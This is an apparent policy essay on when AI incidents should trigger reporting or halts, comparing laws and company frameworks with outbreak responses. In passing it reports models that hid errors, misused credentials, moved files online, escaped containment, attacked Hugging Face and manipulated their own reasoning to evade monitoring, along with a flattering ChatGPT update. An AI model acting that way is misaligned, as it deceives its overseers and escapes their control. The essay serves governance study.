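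In 2026, OpenAI also delayed a planned "adult mode" after its advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachment and access by minors, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). It announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. But it never suspended ChatGPT as a whole, although it did suspend training after one agent contacted a chatbot.

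The difference is partly that a research pause delays future products, whereas withdrawing ChatGPT would have taken away a product that hundreds of millions of people used every week, most of them without harm. American officials made a similar choice when they let cows infected with H5N1 recover instead of culling them.

The slow harm also had no obvious starting point. Almost three years passed between ChatGPT's launch and the published estimate, and the situation did not clearly worsen on any particular day. OpenAI did act quickly when a change was sudden. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained. That update was probably responsible for only a small part of the harm, but the change was obvious and OpenAI could easily reverse it.

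### Will a visible accident bring action?

Some people who worry about AI expect a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make governments act but small enough to leave them time to do so. The idea resembles the theory of focusing events. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made the related argument that developers will notice problems in weaker systems and correct them before much stronger ones arrive.

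COVID-19 is the usual counterexample. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that governments had failed to learn from SARS, ignored the warnings of early 2020 and could not agree in time that the problem was serious. She thought all three failures could recur with AI. Shah replied that people would have more time to make decisions about AI, and that developers could prevent the problems from arising.

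In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that governments had still not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19 had killed millions of people. If so large a disaster could not bring about that agreement, he argued, an AI accident was unlikely to bring about a harder one.

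But COVID-19 is only one case, and SARS and South Korea's MERS outbreak both led to new rules. Even on gain-of-function research, the record is mixed. The US government stopped funding some of it in October 2014, after non-fatal safety lapses at federal laboratories, and lifted the pause three years later. It ordered another pause in May 2025. COVID-19 is also an odd example of a warning shot, because the disaster had already begun by the time most governments were alarmed.

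The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, the Senate opened an investigation, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. OpenAI twice stopped work it wanted to do. The blogger thezvi wrote in August that OpenAI's measures were expensive and, if it kept its promises, more than talk, but that it was treating a deeper problem as ordinary engineering. The second incident, a month later, somewhat supported that criticism.

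Governments have done less. In September, President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and neither applied to its competitors. A company that pauses alone falls behind the others, so it has a strong reason to restart as soon as it has fixed the immediate fault.

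People who still expect a warning shot to prompt action can argue that nobody died in these incidents, and that a deadly accident would bring a stronger response. They may be right, but they could say the same after any accident short of a catastrophe. Their claim would be easier to test if they said beforehand how much harm they think would trigger that response.

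## What current AI rules count as a reportable incident

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents to the authorities once the harm reaches a specified level. Most of the triggers require a death, an injury or damage to something valuable. OpenAI may therefore not have had to tell California about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's chief executive called it the most severe incident the company had seen.

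The table covers the binding rules. They all require reports, and none makes a halt automatic.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Applies on paper, but the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
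| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

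### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them, and general-purpose models according to what they can do. Article 73 belongs to the first set of rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and their providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

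- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 currently has almost nothing to apply to. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier. The regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have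 taken effect on time, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

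A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The Code allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

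*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Evidently, the Commission did not think the companies had told it enough.

### Where California's thresholds apply

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

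1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

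The law's best-known figures (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) come from its definition of catastrophic risk, so they apply only to the second and fourth kinds of incident. Stolen weights or loss of control are reportable if even one person is injured as a result.

Only the second and fourth kinds of incident depend on the figures. On the most natural reading, the second requires harm on that scale to have happened. The fourth requires only that such harm has become materially more likely, so it can apply when nobody has been harmed.

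The definition also requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident in which a model evades the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the agents had deceived the company to get past its controls in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack fits the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better.

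A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The public can also report incidents but cannot read the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised annual summary is not due until January 2027.

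### New York's narrower second version

New York adopted the same four kinds of incident but a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The governor signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

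Both states' deadlines, like those in the International Health Regulations, start only once someone has noticed the incident. Neither would have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

New York had considered a broader trigger. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website required developers to report a "safety incident", which included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An event could count even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The version the legislature passed in 2025 still required companies to disclose each "safety incident" within 72 hours (Willkie, 2025). The 2026 amendment replaced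 that definition with California's definitions, so stolen weights now count only if someone dies or is injured, or if the theft leads to a catastrophe.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. These deadlines concern how companies organise safety work, not what they must report after an incident.

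### Which triggers wait for harm

| Rule | Needs proven harm | Fires on a type of event |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; disrupted infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment | Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, in part |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| California and New York | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; a catastrophe | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk |
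| New York's earlier draft | None | Weight theft, failed controls, unrequested autonomous behaviour or unauthorised use, if it shows increased risk |

Even the triggers in the last column often require a judgement about risk. A Californian developer that finds its model behaving deceptively must decide for itself whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it has reasons to conclude that it doesn't. By contrast, a state that finds one human case of a new influenza subtype must report it without first deciding how dangerous it is.

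### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how such criteria perform on real cases. They devised their own framework for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident is within scope. Military uses, for example, may fall outside it.
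3. It belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights, or loss of the developer's control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors consider them together.
5. The harm falls into a recognised category and reaches at least the fourth of five levels of severity.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
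7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

They then worked through ten incidents and asked what the framework would have recommended.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
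| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These results are weak evidence that the framework works, since the same people wrote it, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. All ten cases were notable, so the test cannot show how often the framework would produce false alarms about ordinary faults.

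Two of the five escalations are also doubtful. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once they grouped the individual cases. But they also write that neither reached level four in any single category of harm, and that the framework cannot add up harm across categories. It is therefore unclear why either was escalated under the framework's rules.

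Although the framework's first criterion allows for different levels of confidence, the ricin case was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The laws similarly require proof of harm before an incident counts as reportable.

### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

The more useful part of the paper is its explanation of why existing laws may miss incidents. The explanation rests mainly on a reading of the laws, because Gomez and colleagues did not check whether SB 53 or the AI Act would require the ten incidents to be reported.

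Gomez and colleagues first criticise rules that require confirmed harm for dangers that a developer can see earlier. A company may notice that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it will probably never see what the thief does with them, and the people who later see the harm may not know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

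Another problem is that the laws assess each incident separately. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a mild or moderate harm, but together they were severe. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. By contrast, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to assess computer failures together if they share a root cause.

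Some thresholds are also hard to apply. An engineer cannot easily tell from a log whether a model has infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds are clear but very high. The EU's financial rules use measurable thresholds that are easier to reach, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

Finally, the laws assume that an incident has a starting point, but ongoing harms, such as the effect of chatbots on people in crisis, may not have one. If any such harm requires a report, reports will be constant and officials will learn nothing new from them, but if it doesn't, officials will never hear about the harm. They could still learn from an unusual rise. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations in which fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but the share grew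 between late 2024 and late 2025.

Their reading of the statutes is mostly right, with a few errors. They write that stolen weights are reportable in California if the theft causes "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but property damage appears only in the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty is narrower, which strengthens their criticism. They also present the 50-casualty and $1 billion figures without explaining that one injury is enough for some incidents. They call California's deception clause the only current trigger that does not need confirmed harm, but overlook the EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches.

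A law that requires only developers to report would miss some incidents, however well it was worded and however low its thresholds were. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado note that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that journalists and intelligence agencies found them instead.

### Acting on what a model can do

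Company safety frameworks use a different kind of trigger, which can apply before any incident occurs. The company lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, calls these if-then commitments. He argues that people can agree on them without agreeing on whether the danger is close.

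Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic's thresholds include help with building weapons of mass destruction and the ability to do AI research autonomously. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. By contrast, most of the reporting laws require someone to establish that harm has occurred.

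Capability thresholds would not catch every kind of incident. OpenAI's model reached the internet in September 2026 because containment failed, which can happen to a model below every threshold. A chatbot can also harm someone in a mental health crisis without having any dangerous capability.

Companies can also weaken their own commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company cannot solve the problem alone. A policy director at METR, which evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually, with no moment that prompts action. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and eight of them had not done so.

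Laws now make some of these commitments enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to follow it, or face fines. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic's change. The EU Code asks companies to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might exceed it. These estimates could give governments time to prepare.

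### China's four phases

Zhang and colleagues propose adding capability thresholds to China's system for handling emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases, and official guidelines from September 2025 apply those phases to generative AI. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

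| Phase | Measures that the proposal suggests for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards for each; open channels between companies and government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict access to the model; fix the fault; report it |
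| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; update the rules; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

Thresholds belong to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which only limit the losses. They want Chinese regulators to require published frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks, partly because Anthropic's change showed how fragile voluntary promises are.

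The proposal would fill a gap, since an incident report can arrive only after something has gone wrong. It would also require much more than China's current system provides. Chinese rules already require security assessments before a public release, but these mostly concern content, discrimination and similar harms. In one survey, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation. Regulators would need to see such results and be able to check them before they could rely on a threshold as a warning.

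Chinese officials have nevertheless acted on a hazard before it caused a disaster. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data.

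## How to set a trigger when harm comes late

If an AI system hurts people within hours of a fault, a rule triggered by injury causes little delay. If the injuries come weeks later, the fault can spread in the meantime, as COVID-19 did while governments waited for deaths. Yet most AI incident laws are triggered by harm, and many countries have no such law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them record that no rule exists.

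### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a fault in an AI agent spreads between companies' computer systems, and the number of affected systems doubles every three days. One in 100 affected systems injures someone, 12 days after the fault reaches it. Investigators need six days to confirm that AI caused the injury, and the developer then needs three days to stop the spread.

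In one out of 20 affected systems, monitoring software also gives an early sign by detecting an unauthorised action on the day the fault arrives. Staff need three days to check it, and stopping the spread takes another three days.

The same reasoning as for the first death in an outbreak gives the rough number of affected systems when the spread stops:

N = (1/p) × 2^((D + C + H)/T)

Here p is the chance that an affected system produces the sign, D is the number of days until the sign appears, C is the time to check it, H is the time to halt, and T is the doubling time. About 20 systems are affected when the first early sign appears, 40 when staff have checked it and the trigger fires, and 80 when the halt takes effect. If the trigger is the first injury instead, about 1,600 systems are affected when it occurs, 6,400 when investigators confirm the cause, and 12,800 when the spread stops.

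| Doubling time | Early sign: when it fires | Early sign: when spread stops | Injury: when it fires | Injury: when spread stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 24 | 28 | 280 | 340 |
| 3 days | 40 | 80 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 1 day | 160 | 1,280 | 26 million | 210 million |

With a doubling time of three days, waiting for an injury makes the problem 160 times as large. The rarity of injuries accounts for a factor of five, the 12-day wait for a factor of 16, and the slower confirmation for a factor of two. Even an instant halt would not make up for this, because 6,400 systems would already be affected by the time investigators confirmed the injury.

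The injuries also make the incident look small. When the injury trigger fires, only about four people have been hurt, but about 128 eventually will be if the halt comes too late to help systems that already have the fault. If the early sign triggers the halt instead, the expected number is below one.

Chance could change these results considerably, as with the first death in an outbreak. Steady growth also could not continue for long in the bottom row, because the fault would run out of systems to affect.

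### Six rules from the outbreaks

The duty to report any human infection with a new influenza subtype depends on the type of event, so it can apply before anyone comes to serious harm. By contrast, COVID-19 spread widely in Wuhan while officials waited for more proof that people could infect one another. For AI, the equivalent events might be the theft of a model's weights or a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it. The list of these events should be short, and an engineer should be able to recognise each one from the logs without first judging how dangerous it is.

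Small incidents should count together if they may share a cause. Early SARS patients in several places were linked to the same Hong Kong hotel, but any one traveller with pneumonia was unremarkable. Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, with a different time window for each. The shared cause has to be fairly specific, because among tens of thousands of mild incidents almost any two will have something in common.

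Investigators should not close a case on the basis of a negative test while a cluster is unexplained. Ebola tests in Bunia came back negative because the cartridge could not detect the virus species the patients had. A laboratory or an AI company should record what each test cannot detect, and try a different method if people keep falling ill or the odd behaviour continues.

This matters more for AI as monitoring gets harder. OpenAI's main monitoring method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely on this less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. If he is right, a lack of warning signs in that reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it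 was a year or two ago.

Somebody also has to decide beforehand who will act and what they will do. Uganda put someone in charge within three hours of confirming Ebola in 2026. By contrast, WHO's committee was still debating in June 2019 whether raising an alarm over Congo's Ebola outbreak would be useful.

American politicians disagree about who should be able to shut down a dangerous AI system. One bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown, while another would leave the decision to the companies (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). A company can act within minutes but loses money by doing so, and a government official, who has no money at stake, will usually hear about the problem later. The law could require the company to stop the system immediately and let a regulator decide when it may restart. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed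 when the company needed it, so whoever makes the decision, the switch should be tested regularly, as California's governor ordered in September.

The first response should be easy to reverse and do little damage if it proves unnecessary, because the evidence will be weak. If COVID-19 had died out in early 2020, South Korea would have lost very little by asking companies to develop tests. Hong Kong could not undo the slaughter of its chickens in 1997, and ordered it only after several people had died. An AI company can suspend one model, as OpenAI has done, or cut one connection.

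Finally, people need to know what will end the response. Toronto relaxed its SARS precautions while unrecognised patients were still infecting others in hospital, and a second wave followed. Ebola responses have a fixed end condition, the 42-day countdown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests from its suspended model's failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Restarting research jobs one type at a time, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, limits the damage from a mistake.

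OpenAI's safety policy is vaguer about what would end a halt at the highest level of risk. According to Fortune (2026), the policy promises to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would therefore set the condition for restarting during the halt, when it would be under the most pressure to make that condition easy to meet.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

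Triggers that fire early will produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, the developer loses control in ten of them, and its alarm catches 99 per cent of the dangerous tasks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

The share of alarms that are real is

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of tasks that are dangerous (the base rate), s is the share of dangerous tasks that the alarm catches, and f is the share of harmless tasks that it flags. The alarm catches about ten dangerous tasks and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 alarms in 100 are false. For half of them to be real, the alarm could flag only one harmless task in 10,000.

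Such an alarm is still useful, because a task that triggers it has about a one in 100 chance of being dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 for a task before any alarm. But one in 100 is too low to justify very expensive action, unless the possible harm is enormous. Because about 99 in 100 alarms are false, staff may also get used to dismissing them and dismiss a real one.

### The vaccine for a pandemic that never came

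The American swine flu programme of 1976 was an expensive response to an early sign. In February, laboratories found a virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended a national vaccination programme with enough vaccine for the whole population. Manufacturers had to decide quickly because they were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise eggs for the vaccine.

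Health services vaccinated about 45 million people against swine flu in ten weeks in autumn 1976 (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). No pandemic had appeared by 16 December, when officials stopped the program because Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, seemed more common than expected among vaccinated people. Several hundred people developed the syndrome and more than 30 of them died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*, though some of those who fell ill would probably have done so without the vaccine.

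Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which they wrote for the next health secretary. In the chapter *Reflections*, they criticise Sencer for treating two decisions as one. The government had to order the vaccine quickly, but it did not have to decide in March to give it to everyone. It could have stored the vaccine and started vaccinating automatically after a second outbreak of a certain size. One of the CDC's advisers had also wanted to stockpile it.

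Sencer and Millar reply that "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction" when lives are at stake. Officials feared the virus would spread faster than health services could vaccinate people. They also point out that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army base and the main epidemic, so a quiet summer in 1976 did not prove the danger was over.

The safety of storing the vaccine depends on how quickly cases would have doubled. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak. If that outbreak had started with 500 cases and doubled every week, it would have reached about 190,000 cases in two months, or around one American in 1,000. If it had doubled every three and a half days, it would have reached about 70 million, although growth would probably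 have slowed before then. Two months was optimistic, since the real programme reached less than a quarter of the population in ten weeks. Stockpiling would therefore have been reasonable only if the states had also prepared their clinics in advance.

The programme's direct cost of 137 million dollars was small compared with that of a pandemic, but the programme also damaged trust in the CDC. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that nobody considered this damage beforehand, although a year without a pandemic was always the more likely outcome. They recommend that officials ask at the start what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Congress's auditors similarly wanted fixed dates for reviewing the programme. Sencer and Millar concede that the programme was harder to change or stop because President Gerald Ford had personally announced it.

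### The criticism of 2009

In June 2009 WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic. WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a virus had spread, not by how ill it made people. Some European governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared one. The illness turned out to be mild for most people. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated only about six million people.

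In 2010 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised WHO and European governments for wasting public money, causing unjustified fear and being secretive about their advisers' possible links to drug companies. In 2011 a review for WHO, chaired by the same Harvey Fineberg, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity.

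Unlike in 1976, the alarm was correct. The virus spread worldwide, and CDC researchers later estimated that it had killed about 280,000 people in its first year. The mistake was to tie a large purchase to a trigger that didn't take severity into account. Governments couldn't wait to learn how severe the virus was before ordering, because vaccine takes months to make. But they could have signed contracts that let them reduce their orders once they knew more. France negotiated a reduction afterwards.

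### How stages change the sum

The developer in the earlier example receives about 1,010 alarms a month. Suppose halting all its research costs 1 million dollars each time, while pausing a single task costs 1,000 dollars. The developer could pause each suspicious task and halt everything only if a second check also found a problem. Assume the second check confirms 90 per cent of real incidents and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of false alarms.

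| Response | Full halts per month | Cost per month | Real incidents missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt after every alarm | 1,010 | $1,010 million | 0.1 |
| Pause the task, then halt if the second check agrees | 29 | $30 million | 1.1 |

Responding in stages saves about 980 million dollars a month and misses one more real incident. It is the better choice unless that incident would cause around a billion dollars in damage.

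The second check also makes a full halt easier to justify. After the first alarm, the chance of real danger is 1 per cent, so a halt that costs 1 million dollars is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 100 million dollars of damage. After the second check, the chance is about 31 per cent, so the halt needs to prevent only a little over 3 million dollars of damage.

The second check must be able to catch the first one's mistakes. Repeating the same test did not help in Bunia. If a missed incident could be catastrophic, the developer should also keep the task paused until someone can explain the alarm, even if the second check finds nothing.

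The main advantage of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work is that a paused task can do no further damage while staff investigate. The delay therefore does much less harm than it would during an outbreak. The rule helps less if the fault has already reached systems that the company does not control.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

AI accidents should be easier to contain than epidemics in some ways. Developers keep logs, whereas contact tracers often have to rely on what sick people remember. A company can also switch off a model. But Stan reports that experts doubt whether one switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which their developers may not control. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

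Software can also spread much faster than a virus, because a program can copy itself in seconds, while an infected person needs days to infect someone else. If the number of copies doubles every hour, a committee that meets the next day will be too late, and only an automatic stop can help.

Other AI incidents do not grow by doubling. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model excessively flattering, reached a huge number of users within days. After that, leaving it in place twice as long would have done roughly twice the harm. In such a case, a delay of a few days adds much less harm than in the worked example, though many people are affected from the start.

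Unlike a virus, an AI model might change its behaviour because it is being monitored. In the worked example, monitoring caught one affected system in 20. If it caught only one in 1,000, the early trigger would still stop the spread at 4,000 systems, compared with 12,800 when waiting for injuries. But if a model learned to avoid the monitoring completely, the early trigger would never fire.

AI incidents also have no known natural course. The 42-day wait after an Ebola outbreak is based on an incubation period known from thousands of patients. Nobody knows how long a faulty model might behave well before it fails again, so 42 days without a failure would prove little. A developer should therefore have to show that it has found and fixed the cause before restarting. OpenAI admits that its proposed safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each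 gain in capability adds new complexity.

The most serious difference may be that the developer holds the evidence and also loses time and money by halting work. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six incidents the company disclosed in September all involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused login details and moved files online. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of these incidents.

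Governments have the same conflict of interest over outbreaks, as China did in 2003. But SARS patients eventually appeared in other countries' hospitals, while an incident inside a laboratory may never have an outside witness. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Auditors would need access to the logs, or they could check only what the company chose to show them.

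### Near misses and tolerance limits

Aviation deals with this problem by making it safe for people to report their own mistakes. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents and near misses without fear of disciplinary action, unless they were grossly negligent. International aviation rules also require investigators to examine serious near misses without assigning blame.

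This would suit AI well, because engineers often know about a failure long before anyone is hurt. In the worked example, only one affected system in 100 injures someone, so people could learn from reports about the other 99. But AI companies should not get the same protection as their employees. A company that could avoid all penalties by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

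Near-miss reports are less useful for harm that has no clear beginning, such as the effect of chatbots on people in a mental health crisis. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing tolerance limits from finance. Banks expect some fraud, compare their losses with a normal level, and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to their services would be intolerable.

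For ChatGPT, the limit could apply to the share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI estimated at 0.07 per cent. If a regulator set the limit at 0.09 per cent, the trigger would fire when about 160,000 more of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed these signs each week. A limit on the share works better than a limit on the number of people, because the number would rise with ChatGPT's popularity even if the product became no more harmful.

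A tolerance limit treats the present level as normal. If chatbots are already harming many of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate, a trigger based on an increase will not help them. Companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, while Anthropic measures whether a conversation might disempower the user, so a regulator could not combine or compare their figures.

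Raw counts of incidents make poor triggers for similar reasons. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that reports may increase because a product is more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists are paying more attention. They found an average reporting delay of 170 days across 75 self-driving car incidents covered by the media. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions and publishes the distance they drive, which makes it possible to calculate collisions per mile. Few other AI products have comparable figures.

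Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts, rather than an automatic trigger based on counts, should use the data to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading quickly or established. That is sensible for slow harms, where a wrong announcement could do damage and a few weeks matter little. It would be a mistake for an incident that doubles every three days, because the problem would grow fivefold if the panel took a week to meet.
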